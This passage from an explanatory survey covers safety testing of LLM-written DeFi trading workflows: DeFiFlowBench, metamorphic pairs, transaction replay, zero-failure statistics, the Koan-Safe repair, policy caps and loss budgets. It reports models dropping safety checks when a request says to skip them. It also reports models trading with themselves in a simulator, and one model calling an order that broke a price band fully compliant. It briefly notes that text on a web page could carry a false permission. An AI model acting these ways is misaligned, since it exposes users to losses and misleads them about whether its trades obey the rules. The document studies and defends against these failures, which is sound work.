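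Dividing each rejection rate by the share of sessions with at least one order gives about 15.5% for Astra, 12.9% for Claude Fable and 22.8% for Kimi, so Astra no longer has the lowest rate. Luo and colleagues warn that a low rejection rate need not mean better use of the rules.

### Does the static score predict safe trades?

The execution test determined 715 outcomes across the main held-out runs. None of the 266 outcomes from workflows that had passed the static safety score was unsafe. Of the other 449, 104 were unsafe.

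This supports the static score less strongly than it appears to. The 104 unsafe executions equal the sum of the counts for the direct, constrained and few-shot prompts. Based on their published rates, only about 30 workflows from those prompts passed the static score. All the other passes came from systems with no unsafe executions, such as the safety-instructed models and Koan-Safe, so they aren't evidence that the score separates safe workflows from unsafe ones.

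The test also makes some of the agreement automatic, because the pool doesn't change between the gate's calculation and the swap. Any swap behind a working gate of 5% or less must therefore have an impact of 5% or less. The informative result is that no workflow that passed had a gate loose enough to let its own order through at more than 5%. Kumar and colleagues claim that there were no swaps above 5% only when they read thresholds as percentage points.

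The static score is only a rough indicator of unsafe behavior. About three quarters of the workflows that failed it did nothing unsafe, although many of those made no trades.

### Testing pairs of requests

A request often has no single correct workflow, so a tester can't check the output against a right answer. Metamorphic testing instead compares related runs. The tester changes a source input in a known way to make a follow-up input, then checks whether the two outputs relate as they should. Chen originally proposed the method for ordinary software, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026).

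*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) formally states that if an input relation holds between two or more inputs, a corresponding output relation should hold between their outputs. For a trading workflow, the input relation might be that two requests are identical except that one amount is 100 times larger. The output relation would then be that the larger request has protection at least as strong as the smaller one's.

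*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of AI agents under stress, compares the final state of the system rather than the text or the steps that led to it. By that standard, two wordings of the same swap request should leave the user with the same tokens, even if the model generates two different graphs.

Kumar and colleagues tested 34 pairs of requests with five kinds of change. The table gives the number of violations for the direct and safety-instructed prompts. The totals differ because some pairs did not apply to every system.

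| Change to the request | What should follow | Direct, Gemini | Direct, GPT | Safety-instructed, Gemini | Safety-instructed, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount 100 times larger | protection does not weaken | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold | the workflow becomes stricter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Added instruction to skip safety checks | the checks remain | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Different wording | protection stays the same | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
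| Essential detail removed | the model does not invent it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All violations | | 15 of 32 | 16 of 33 | 4 of 30 | 2 of 28 |

Most violations with the direct prompt came from larger amounts and instructions to skip the checks. Even if the model changes nothing, a workflow without a gate can be harmless for 1 ETH and unsafe for 100 ETH.

In the benchmark, an instruction to skip the checks must have no effect. This is a policy choice, and it suits a service for the public better than a tool for professional traders.

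The safety instruction reduced the violations from almost half of the applicable pairs to 13% for Gemini and 7% for GPT. Each model still ignored a stricter threshold once, though neither had an unsafe execution on the held-out requests. Testing against the 5% limit can't detect this kind of mistake. If a user tightens a limit from 3% to 1% and the workflow keeps 3%, a trade that loses 2% is safe by the benchmark's standard but breaks the user's instruction.

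Metamorphic tests can miss bad outputs because the expected relation can hold between two of them. If the model sets a 50% gate for both 1 ETH and 100 ETH, the test passes because the protection has not weakened, even though both gates are too loose. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues treat the pairs as additional evidence. There are also only 34 pairs across five kinds of change, so a difference of one or two violations means little.

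### Replaying transactions on a copy of Ethereum

A pool with invented reserves leaves out most of what can go wrong on a real exchange. In *INTENT2TX*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on a copy of Ethereum. They collected successful transactions from 300 days between March 2025 and January 2026, and had a language model write the request a user might have made for each. This gave 29,921 requests that need a single transaction and 1,575 that need several. Sixteen models, given an address book of common contracts, then had to turn a sample of the requests back into transactions.

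For the execution test, Pan and colleagues copied the state of Ethereum one block before the original transaction. They ran the original and the generated transaction on that state and checked whether the generated one executed. If it did, they compared the resulting changes in account balances, allowing a difference of less than 1%. The results cover only requests for a single transaction where the original ran successfully on the copy.

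Each model worked once from the request alone and once with three similar examples. These are the results for four of the sixteen:

| Model | Executed, no examples | Matched the intended state, no examples | Executed, with examples | Matched the intended state, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 61.8% | 54.1% | 74.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 60.5% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 47.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
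| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 20.8% | 50.5% | 49.2% |

Without examples, 1.1% to 7.7% of transactions executed but missed the intended state, depending on which of the sixteen models generated them. With examples, the range was 0.8% to 4.7%. For GPT 5.2 without examples, about one in eight executed transactions missed the intended state. Far more transactions did not execute at all, at least a quarter for every model. But executing with the wrong result is the more expensive mistake, because the money has already moved, while a failed transaction costs the user a fee at most.

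The published failures are often basic. When asked to sell a token for ETH, Llama 3.1 8B chose the function that spends ETH to buy tokens. It also wrote decimals where the contract accepts only whole numbers, so the transaction would have failed anyway. Ministral 14B, a small open model, filled in an address of all zeros.

Comparing the text alone would have underrated the models, because different functions and settings can produce the same result. Without examples, GPT 5.2 almost exactly reproduced the original transaction for only 6% of single-transaction requests, but it reached the intended state in 54.1% of the execution tests.

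The test can pass a costly trade because the intended state is whatever the original trader received. If that trader lost 30% to price impact, a faithful copy of the trade counts as a success. The test can also miss a lack of slippage protection. Nobody else trades on the tester's private copy, so a generated swap with a minimum payout of zero leaves the same balances as one with a strict minimum. DeFiFlowBench's static pool has the same weakness.

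*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also runs generated transactions on a copy of the BNB Smart Chain blockchain and restores its saved state before each of the 107 tasks. The scores measure whether the model completed the task and take little account of the price. A typical single-step task gives 30 points for a successful transaction, 20 each for the correct contract and function, and 30 for the correct change of state. A swap could therefore earn 70 of 100 points even if the account ends up with the wrong amount of tokens.

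### What zero failures prove

A test with no unsafe executions doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose a generator produces an unsafe trade with probability p each time. The probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the general result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

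| Clean tests | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 26 | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 52 | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For the 52 clean outcomes from Koan-Safe, the bound on the unsafe rate is about 6%. But only 26 of those outcomes were completed trades, and a blocked or unfilled order by definition can't be unsafe. For completed trades alone, the bound rises to about 11%.

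Even 52 clean outcomes are strong evidence against a common failure. A generator that was unsafe a third of the time, as with the ordinary prompts, would pass 52 independent tests less than once in a billion attempts. The tests provide almost no evidence about rare failures. A generator that makes one ruinous trade in a thousand would pass all 52 about 95% of the time, yet a service that handles thousands of orders a day would typically make at least one such trade daily.

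The formula requires independent tests, but requests from the same authors often resemble each other, and a model that handles one correctly will probably handle a close variant too. If the 52 outcomes carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the bound would be 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports an upper limit of 13.9% when a clean result is counted over 20 components and 5.4% when the same result is counted over 54 finer divisions of them. The protocol uses the count of 20 for its safety claim and treats the other as descriptive.

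The 715 outcomes in DeFiFlowBench need similar care because they are far from 715 independent tests. Many systems answered the same 87 requests.

The tests also have to resemble real use, which Kaur treats as a separate condition that running more tests cannot satisfy. If real users sell obscure tokens into tiny pools but the tests use popular tokens and moderate amounts, a bound of 6% doesn't apply to those users. A tester can deliberately include huge orders and thin pools, but the resulting failure rate is then a poor guide to how often ordinary users would lose money.

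Difficult tests find faults much faster. Kaur considers a test that finds harm 90% of the time in a dangerous system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. Kaur calculates that one clean result from this test gives as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand harm. A missing price-impact gate is especially easy to find, because in a constant-product pool, one order for half the reserve exposes it every time.

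### The untested graph and stronger models

DeFiFlowBench never executes the full graph. The test program reads the settings, applies the gate if the workflow declares one, and makes the trade itself. In the earlier workflow, where a branch sends small orders around the gate, the test would apply the gate to those orders too and could label the workflow safe. The structural check from the previous section finds this branch, so a tester needs both checks.

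The test program also does not simulate transfers between blockchains, other traders moving the price, or bots trying to profit from the order. When a workflow combines several operations, the program runs only the swap.

Each result also comes from one run per prompt and model, with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at zero. Yang and colleagues ran each of their 20 models five times. GPT-5's total ranged from 7,241 to 8,121 out of a possible 10,700, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8,017 to 8,403. That study used a higher temperature and new amounts in every round, so repeated runs of DeFiFlowBench might vary less. Even so, 14 versus 17 unsafe executions in a single run is weak evidence that one prompt or model is safer than another.

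Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DeFiFlowBench or run it on a leading model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini are small models, and stronger ones may well add the gate without a reminder. Other trading tests offer some evidence on stronger models, but none of it settles whether they would do so.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 legitimate tasks in a simulated order book, the list of buy and sell offers on an exchange. When the task was to keep offers on both sides of the market, the simulator raised an alert whenever a model traded with itself. Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions and Haiku in 2 of 120. Sonnet also traded much more, which gave it more chances to make the mistake. Adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the prompt reduced Sonnet's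 count to 2 of 30. Like the safety instruction in DeFiFlowBench, the reminder helped a great deal, but here it didn't remove the problem.

With a gate, the alerts fell to zero for both models. Nandi and colleagues point out that this had to happen, because the gate rejects exactly the orders that would trigger the alert.

ReguSim has the strongest models, but it can't show this kind of loss because it fills every accepted order completely at the current price, so a huge order gets the same price as a tiny one. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) compared twelve trading strategies on identical market paths under six sets of execution assumptions, and found that their ranking depended on how the simulator filled their orders.

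ReguSim recorded a mistake that would matter just as much for a price-impact limit. An older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and described the order as complying with every rule.

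## Do default safety parameters help when a loose limit is already set?

The unsafe trades in DeFiFlowBench usually came from workflows that had no price-impact gate. Koan-Safe, the repair method that Kumar and colleagues built, uses ordinary software to add the gate after the model has written the workflow. None of the workflows it repaired made an unsafe trade on the held-out requests. But if the model has already set a gate at 50%, Koan-Safe leaves it unchanged.

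### How Koan-Safe repairs a workflow

Koan-Safe has three stages. In the first, a parser that uses no language model extracts the kind of task, the tokens, the amount, any limits and the blockchains from the request. It prompts the user for clarification if the request names no token it recognizes, gives the same source and destination, or omits the destination for a transfer between blockchains. It did this for nine of the 12 held-out requests that needed clarification.

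In the second stage, a generator drafts the workflow. The rules version fills in a template for the kind of task, and the LLM version uses a language model to write the draft. The hybrid version also uses the model's draft, but adds trade details that the parser found in the request but the model left out.

The third stage is the repair layer. It adds the safety steps required for that kind of task, restores the required connections, and supplies any of these settings that the draft lacks:

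- a slippage tolerance
- a price-impact gate with a concrete threshold
- the number of confirmations to wait for in a transfer between blockchains
- an expiry time for orders
- the user's own address as the recipient of a transfer between blockchains

The layer doesn't check the trade itself, so an amount the model invented stays in the workflow. It needs no model call and takes a median of 2.3 microseconds per workflow.

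### The same drafts with and without the repair

A model may write two different workflows for the same request, which makes it hard to tell what a repair contributed. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by testing each draft both with and without the repair layer. They recovered the drafts from saved responses and, before testing, confirmed that the layer turned each one into exactly the workflow they had saved.

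| Generator | Static safety score, layer off | Static safety score, layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| LLM, Gemini | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| LLM, GPT | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid, Gemini | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Hybrid, GPT | 0.00 | 0.57 |

With the layer off, the variants made 14 to 17 unsafe trades each. With it on, they made none.

The best variant, the hybrid with Gemini, raised the number of requests passing the static score from one to 50 out of 75. The best ordinary prompt, which told Gemini to make the workflow safe, passed on 25. The hybrid passed on 26 requests where that prompt failed, and failed on only one where it passed, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hybrid beat the LLM version by only two requests, which could easily be chance.

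The fall in unsafe trades is better evidence for the layer than the rise in the static score, because the same team wrote the score and the repair, and the layer adds what the score requires. But the safety instruction also brought unsafe trades to zero, with no repair. The layer's advantage is that it adds a missing gate whether or not the model follows instructions. It is much less reliable at repairing unfamiliar structures. The hybrid had the required graph on all the easy held-out requests but only 25% of the hard ones.

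If one of the drafts had contained a gate loose enough to admit its own costly order, the layer would have kept the gate and the trade would have gone through. None did, at least if the thresholds are percentage points. The drafts from these two small models were dangerous because they left gates out. If a more capable model filled in every field, the layer would have less to add and would keep any bad values the model had set.

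### Filling a gap and lowering a ceiling

Default injection, which is what the repair layer does with settings, adds a value only where there is none. A policy cap also overrides a value that is too loose. Kumar and colleagues later wrote one that limits price impact to 3% and slippage tolerance to 1%. For price impact, the two procedures amount to this:

```
inject_default:
    if limit is missing:
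        limit = DEFAULT

apply_cap:
    if limit is missing or invalid:
        limit = 3%
    else:
        limit = min(limit, 3%)
```

Suppose that DEFAULT is also 3%, and that the workflow sells 100 ETH into the earlier example pool, at a loss of 9.3%:

| Limit in the draft | Limit after default injection | Result | Limit after policy cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 3% | blocked | 3% | blocked |
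| 1% | 1% | blocked | 1% | blocked |
| 50% | 50% | sells at a loss of 9.3% | 3% | blocked |
| "low" | "low" | cannot run | 3% | blocked |

The third row is the whole problem with default injection. The draft has a limit, so there is no gap to fill.

The last row is more debatable. For a sale of 10 ETH, which loses 1.3%, the cap would replace "low" with 3% and let the trade go ahead, while default injection would leave "low" in place and the workflow could not run. But if the model garbled one field, it may have garbled others, so there is a good case for stopping and asking the user.

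Leaving the invalid value in place is safe only if the trading software rejects it, as the benchmark's test program does. Other software might accept it. Many programming languages use NaN ("not a number") for the result of a failed calculation, and checking whether a number is greater than NaN always returns false. If the limit were NaN, a gate that blocks a trade when its impact is greater than the limit would never block anything.

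### The 36-case grid

Kumar and colleagues tried both procedures on every combination of four trade amounts and nine thresholds, which included missing, fractional, permissive and invalid values.

| Outcome | Default injection | Policy cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trade | 2 | 0 |
| Safe trade | 10 | 16 |
| Blocked by the gate | 12 | 20 |
| Cannot run | 12 | 0 |

The 3% cap must have blocked both unsafe trades, because each had an impact above 5%. Sixteen trades still completed under the cap, four more than with default injection, because the cap replaced invalid thresholds that had kept workflows from running.

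Kumar and colleagues designed the cap after they had seen the failure, so they treat the grid as an engineering check and leave the cap out of their main ranking. The result was also nearly inevitable, since nothing moves the test pool's price between the check and the trade. The grid confirms that the code works as intended, but it can't show how often real workflows contain loose limits. The testers picked the amounts and thresholds, so two unsafe trades in 36 is not a failure rate.

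The cap does nothing about an edge that bypasses the gate, so the deletion check described earlier is still necessary.

### How much of a pool each cap admits

A percentage limit means little until it is turned into an order size. For a constant-product pool with a 0.3% fee, the earlier price-impact formula can be solved for f, the share of the reserve that a trader can sell before the loss reaches a cap c:

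f = 1 / (1 − c) − 1 / 0.997

The other columns apply this to the example pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC.

| Cap on price impact | Share of the reserve admitted in one trade | Largest sale (ETH) | Largest loss (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.8% | 28 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 50 | 7,400 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 108 | 32,400 |
| 25% | 33.0% | 330 | 248,000 |
| 50% | 99.7% | 997 | 1,495,000 |

Raising the cap from 5% to 25% makes the largest possible loss about 33 times larger, because the trader can sell more and lose a bigger share of what they sell.

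The table covers a single trade. If a workflow loops and makes ten back-to-back sales of 27.9 ETH, each stays within the 3% cap, but together they lose about 22% of what the ETH was worth at the starting price.

### Aave Shield

Aave introduced Aave Shield after the $50.4 million swap of March 2026 to block swaps with a price impact above 25%. In a single pool, that limit allows an order worth up to a third of the reserve. This is very loose for everyday trades, though it would easily have stopped the March swap. The SushiSwap pool held 17.65 WETH, so a 25% cap would have allowed an order of about 5.8 WETH, worth some $12,400, whereas the actual order put in nearly 18,000 WETH. Shield would also have blocked the better quotes that CoW's software rejected, which meant a loss of about 90%.

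Shield gives less protection when an order is huge and the market is bad but not extreme. A $50.4 million swap with a 24% impact would pass and lose about $12.1 million. Adding a limit on the loss in dollars would catch that trade without stopping someone who is willing to lose 24% of $100.

The user can also switch Shield off. AMBCrypto reports that Aave wanted traders to still be able to make swaps at extreme prices. To do so, they must disable the protection themselves in the settings, according to The Block. That is more deliberate than ticking a box halfway through a trade, and for a person it is probably a real improvement. But if the setting stays off afterward, the next trade is unprotected too.

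A default safety parameter may not protect a generated workflow if the model can change it. Documentation from Cosmos, a network of connected blockchains, describes a swap service with a parameter called "allow_unsafe". By default it is false, and the service rejects a swap if the price impact is above 10% or if the dollar value coming out is more than 10% below the value going in. It also rejects the swap if it can calculate neither figure, a sensible precaution that a simple gate could lack. If the parameter is true, the service returns the route with a warning instead. A model that writes the request can set this parameter as easily as it sets the amount, and the warning won't stop the trade unless other software acts on it.

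STON.fi's *What do price impact, swap rate, blockchain fee, and minimum received mean?*, a help page from another decentralized exchange, gives default limits of 5% for price impact and 1% for slippage, both of which users can change. If a swap exceeds the price impact limit, the exchange blocks it when it goes through a service called Omniston and otherwise asks the user to confirm. Uniswap's *What is price impact?* describes a warning that users can dismiss by choosing "Swap Anyway". A workflow that relies on one exchange's default may therefore lose its hard limit when it moves to another.

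### What does 0.5 mean?

The prompts in DeFiFlowBench did not specify whether 0.5 meant 0.5% or 50%. When Kumar and colleagues reinterpreted the 53 ambiguous thresholds as fractions, 17 outcomes changed, seven of them to unsafe trades.

The other ten changes were presumably trades with an impact of 5% or less that the gate had blocked when it read the limit as percentage points. Reading the limit as a fraction makes the gate a hundred times looser, which can ruin the user. But a model that writes 0.05 may well mean 5%. If the gate reads 0.05 as percentage points, the limit is below the pool's 0.3% fee, and the gate blocks every trade.

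A policy cap alone doesn't prevent unit errors. If the cap is 3 percentage points and the existing limit is 0.5, the limit counts as stricter and stays unchanged. If the trading software then reads 0.5 as a fraction, the workflow runs with a 50% limit. Software should convert the limit to a known unit before applying the cap, then pass on the result in that same unit.

It would be better to remove the ambiguity when the model writes the workflow. Kumar and colleagues recommend a format that states the unit. For example, a field could accept only whole basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a 3% limit would be 300. The software would then reject 0.5 immediately because it isn't a whole number. The styles are easy to mix. On the Cosmos page, the threshold is ".10" but a bad trade is "98.6915%".

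Two components can also use the same unit but measure different things. The Cosmos page says its limit applies to a swap that "will move the on-chain price by more than 10%", but its error message compares the price of the swap with the market price. Selling 100 ETH into the example pool loses the seller 9.3%, but it lowers the pool's price by 17%, from 3,000 to about 2,480 USDC. A 10% limit therefore blocks this sale if it applies to the change in the pool's price, but allows it if it applies to the gap between the swap price and the market price.

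### When the user asks to skip the checks

Some requests in the benchmark tell the model to ignore safety. Koan-Safe restores the price-impact gate if the model leaves it out, but if the model sets the gate to 100%, Koan-Safe keeps that value. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that resistance to such requests depends on the draft and that they can't guarantee it.

In tests with paired requests, none of the five Koan-Safe variants weakened its protection when the user asked to skip the checks, whereas the direct prompts often did. Koan-Safe had three failures of other kinds, all with Gemini: the LLM version mishandled a stricter threshold twice, and the hybrid changed its protection once when only the wording of the request had changed. The results on skipped checks are encouraging, but they fit the earlier finding that these models tend to omit gates. They are limited evidence about a model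 that would obey the user by writing 100%.

A policy cap handles both cases, because it lowers the 100% gate to 3%. It also blocks the trade when a user understands the cost and wants to go ahead anyway. Whoever runs the service decides whether to allow such trades. If they do, the text of the request is a poor place for the permission, because the model could misread it or pick up a similar sentence from a web page. The user could instead grant an exception for one trade, up to a stated loss, on a separate screen that the model cannot control. The software would then raise the cap for that trade only.

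### Earlier experience with default slippage

Exchanges debated default slippage limits long before language models wrote workflows, particularly because of sandwich attacks. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) described how a low default makes trades fail when several people use the pool at once, while a high default lets attackers profit. *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) calculated suitable tolerances for trades of $10 to $100,000 in eight pools and concluded that no fixed default could suit them all.

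Until March 2023, Uniswap suggested a default tolerance of 0.5% for every trade. It then switched to a default equal to the network fee for the swap divided by the value of the trade, with a minimum of 0.1% and a maximum of 5%. If the network fee is $5, a $1,000 trade gets a tolerance of 0.5%, and a $100,000 trade gets the minimum of 0.1%. The new default is meant to keep an attacker's possible gain below the cost of the attack.

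Chemaya, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *The Power of Default*, using SushiSwap for comparison because it kept its 0.5% default that month. The losses below include those from sandwich attacks and the network fees for trades that failed because the price had moved too far.

| Exchange | Traders | Loss per $100 traded, before | Loss per $100 traded, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
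| Uniswap | all | 3.7 cents | 1.7 cents | 54.7% |
| Uniswap | those using the default | 13.7 cents | 1.4 cents | 90.0% |
| SushiSwap | all | 8.2 cents | 7.1 cents | 13.5% |
| SushiSwap | those using the default | 13.7 cents | 13.0 cents | 4.9% |

The contrast between the two exchanges is good evidence that the new default worked. But the data cover a single month and actively traded pools, and Chemaya and colleagues could not separate people from bots.

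Before the change, only 24% of the Uniswap trades whose tolerance could be inferred used the default, compared with 67% on SushiSwap. Another 7.3% of the Uniswap trades had a tolerance of 10%. A better default doesn't help those traders because they had already set their own tolerance, just as default injection doesn't help a workflow that already has a 50% gate.

A carefully calculated default can also protect against the wrong risk. In the Aave case, the suggested slippage tolerance was 1.21%, but an Aave engineer said "the core issue wasn't slippage". The engineer, quoted by Web3 Is Going Just Great (2026), a site that catalogs crypto failures, said the problem was that the user had accepted a quote with 99% price impact.

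### Do tight caps refuse trades that people want?

Default limits block some reasonable trades. In the example pool, the 3% cap blocks every sale above 28 ETH, including sales of up to 50 ETH that the benchmark would count as safe. Someone holding a token whose price is falling fast may sensibly accept a loss of 10% now to avoid a loss of 60% by the evening. Uniswap's *How to Minimize Slippage on Your Swaps* (2025) warns that a tight slippage tolerance can also make trades fail when the price is moving.

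For slippage, data from 2023 suggest that failed trades cost far less than attacks. In the trades Chemaya and colleagues examined, sandwich attacks took $16.6 million in a month, while failures caused by slippage limits cost about $79,000 in network fees. 81% of successful Uniswap trades saw no unexpected price movement. But fees are only part of the cost of a failed trade. If the price keeps falling while the seller tries again, the delay may cost much more, and this matters most in a crash.

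When an order is refused for price impact, the seller can often use a deeper pool or sell in pieces far enough apart for the price to recover. Neither helps much if every pool is thin and the token is collapsing. The 36-case grid doesn't show how common that is, because its 20 blocked orders weren't drawn from real users' trades.

A single cap doesn't handle both situations well. A service could limit generated workflows to losses of about 3% or 5% and let the user, but not the model, approve a larger loss for a particular trade. Brokers make a similar distinction between soft and hard blocks. Aave's 25% makes more sense as the upper limit for such exceptions than as the everyday limit, and $50 million orders would still need a dollar limit.

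## Can a maximum loss be proved before anything runs?

In the 36-case grid, the 3% policy cap blocked both unsafe trades, but the grid included only four amounts. A proof can cover every amount in pools of every size. For a single swap in a constant-product pool, the proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. But it relies on an accurate description of the market, and a proved limit on the percentage loss still allows a huge total loss if the order is large or the workflow keeps selling.

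### The claim to prove

Let M be the set of market states that the claim covers, such as all constant-product pools with a 0.3% fee. For each state m, let A(m) be the set of actions that the workflow's limits admit. The claim is then:

for every m in M and every a in A(m), loss(m, a) ≤ L

The limit L can be a percentage or a sum of money, and an action can be one trade or a whole series.

A test checks this inequality for only one market state and one action, so even many tests can miss a dangerous range of orders. The earlier workflow that let orders below 10,000 USDC skip the gate would pass any number of tests with larger orders. A single counterexample refutes the claim, so it makes sense to search for one directly.

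### Searching for a counterexample

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that takes a list of conditions on unknown quantities and searches for either values that meet all the conditions or a proof that none exist. On hard problems, it may stop without finding either.

To check a gate, the tester asks for an order that gets through it and still loses more than 5%. Let a be the amount of ETH sold into the example pool of 1,000 ETH. The price-impact formula from the first section can be rearranged to avoid division, which gives these conditions for a 50% gate:

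```
a > 0
997 >= 0.50 * (1000 + 0.997 * a)    # the gate admits the order
997 <  0.95 * (1000 + 0.997 * a)    # the loss is above 5%
```

Any amount between about 49.6 and 997 ETH meets all three. The solver returns one such amount as a witness, for example 100 ETH, which loses 9.3% when sold. A 5% gate changes 0.50 to 0.95 in the second line, which then contradicts the third, so the solver finds no witness.

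The tester can also replace the 1,000 with an unknown reserve x and the 997 with 0.997x. The two lines still contradict each other for every x, so the result holds for pools of any size.

The contradiction is obvious here because the gate and the claim apply the same formula to the same numbers. A solver is more useful when the formulas or numbers might differ. For example, the trading software might read a threshold of 0.5 in the workflow as a fraction, which means 50%. If the tester encodes that reading, the solver finds a costly order. If the tester encodes each route from the quote to the swap with its own conditions, the solver will also find small orders that skip the gate and lose more than 5% in a thin pool.

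### What the proof assumes

The proof above assumes that the pool's reserves stay the same between the check and the trade. Suppose a workflow tries to sell 49 ETH, which has an impact of 4.9% and passes the 5% gate. If another trader sells 10 ETH after the check but before the workflow's trade, the payout falls to about 137,047 USDC, which is 6.8% less than the 49 ETH were worth at the price the gate used.

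The slippage tolerance closes this gap. If the gate admits an impact of at most g, the quote is at least (1 − g) times the order's value. If the tolerance is s, the exchange cancels any trade that pays less than (1 − s) times the quote. Every completed trade therefore satisfies

loss ≤ 1 − (1 − g)(1 − s).

With a 5% gate and a 1% tolerance, a trade can lose at most 5.95%. The sale of 49 ETH would cancel, because its minimum payout is about 138,335 USDC. This bound requires both limits, and it holds whatever other traders do after the quote, as long as the exchange enforces the minimum.

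The assumption about the price source is more serious. The gate measures impact from the pool's own price, which someone may already have moved. Suppose another trader has just sold 500 ETH into the example pool, and ETH still costs 3,000 USDC elsewhere. The pool's price is now about 1,335 USDC. A sale of 50 ETH has an impact of only 3.5%, so it passes the gate. It brings in about 64,400 USDC for ETH worth 150,000 USDC elsewhere, a loss of 57%. The theorem is still true, but it only limits the loss measured against the pool's price. To rule this out, the tester has to add a condition that the pool's price is close to an independent one, and the trading software has to check it before trading.

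The formula also has to match the exchange. Pools with other fees or pricing rules need their own formulas, and if a token deducts a charge from every transfer, the real payout would be smaller than the calculated one.

### A percentage doesn't limit the money

A 5% cap allows a loss of up to $2.5 million on a $50 million order. In a single constant-product pool, that order would stay within the cap only if the pool held at least about $1 billion of the token being sold, but routing software can combine many pools.

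The simplest remedy is to limit the notional value of each trade. If that limit is N, and the gate and tolerance keep the loss within 5.95%, no trade can lose more than 0.0595 × N. A limit of $10,000 brings the maximum loss down to $595.

### Small sales that add up

This doesn't yet account for repeated sales. Suppose a workflow with a 3% gate sells its 100 ETH in four lots of 25, and nobody else trades in between. In the table, the gate compares each payout with the pool's price just before that sale.

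| Sale | Pool price before the sale (USDC) | Payout (USDC) | Impact at the gate | Loss by the pool's current price (USDC) | Loss by the starting price (USDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 72,957 | 2.7% | 2,043 | 2,043 |
| 2 | 2,856 | 69,487 | 2.7% | 1,904 | 5,513 |
| 3 | 2,721 | 66,260 | 2.6% | 1,777 | 8,740 |
| 4 | 2,597 | 63,253 | 2.6% | 1,661 | 11,747 |
| Total | | 271,957 | | 7,386 | 28,043 |

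As with the ten small orders in the first section, every sale passes, yet the total loss is 9.3%.

The real loss is three times the maximum that the per-sale limits imply. Under those limits, four sales of at most 75,000 USDC, each losing at most 3%, would lose at most 9,000 USDC in total. But after the first sale, the gate measures from a price that the workflow itself has pushed down, so most of the loss never appears in its measurements. The measured losses add up to only about 7,400 USDC, so their sum can't serve as a maximum either.

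### A loss budget for the whole run

A cumulative limit therefore needs a price fixed before the first trade. Let p0 be that price and B the most that the whole run may lose:

```
at the start:
    p0 = independent reference price
    spent = 0

before selling an amount a:
    worst_loss = max(0, p0 * a - minimum_payout)
    if spent + worst_loss > B:
        refuse the trade

after the sale:
    spent = spent + max(0, p0 * a - amount_received)
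```

The total loss starts at zero, which is within the budget. The exchange never pays less than the minimum payout, so a sale's real loss can't exceed the worst loss that the software checked in advance. If the total loss was within the budget before a sale, it is therefore still within the budget afterward. By induction, the total loss stays within the budget after any number of sales.

The argument doesn't use the pool's formula, so it holds for any exchange that enforces a minimum payout. This makes it more robust than the proof for the gate.

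With a budget of 9,000 USDC and a slippage tolerance of 1%, the first two lots of 25 ETH go through and lose a total of 7,556 USDC. The third lot could lose up to 9,403 USDC more, so the software rejects it. The user keeps 50 ETH, which a workflow that waits can sell once other traders have brought the price back.

One drawback of the budget is that if ETH falls 5% in ordinary trading, a workflow that sells over a whole day may use up a 3% budget without having traded badly. Some users would want the workflow to stop there, but others would want it to update the reference price. Updating is reasonable if the new price comes from a market that the workflow's own sales barely affect. Taking it from the same pool would bring back the four-lot problem.

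The software must also count every trade against the same budget. Two copies of a workflow, each with its own budget of 9,000 USDC, can lose 18,000 USDC in total. If several trades can be pending at once, the software has to reserve the largest possible loss for each one from the budget until that trade completes or fails.

| Limit | What it bounds | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Price-impact gate and slippage tolerance | the percentage lost in one trade | the reference price is sound and the exchange enforces the minimum payout |
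| Notional limit, added to the two above | the money lost in one trade | the software values the order correctly |
| Cumulative loss budget | the money lost in the whole run | the price stays fixed, the exchange enforces the minimum and every trade counts |
| Cumulative limit on tokens sold | the tokens that can leave the account | every trade counts |

The last limit is crude, but it doesn't depend on prices. A workflow that may sell at most 10 ETH in total can't lose more than that, even if every price it reads is wrong.

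### Model checking an agent's plan

Existing tools can prove similar properties of plans, code and permissions, although none of the studies discussed here tested a limit on trading losses.

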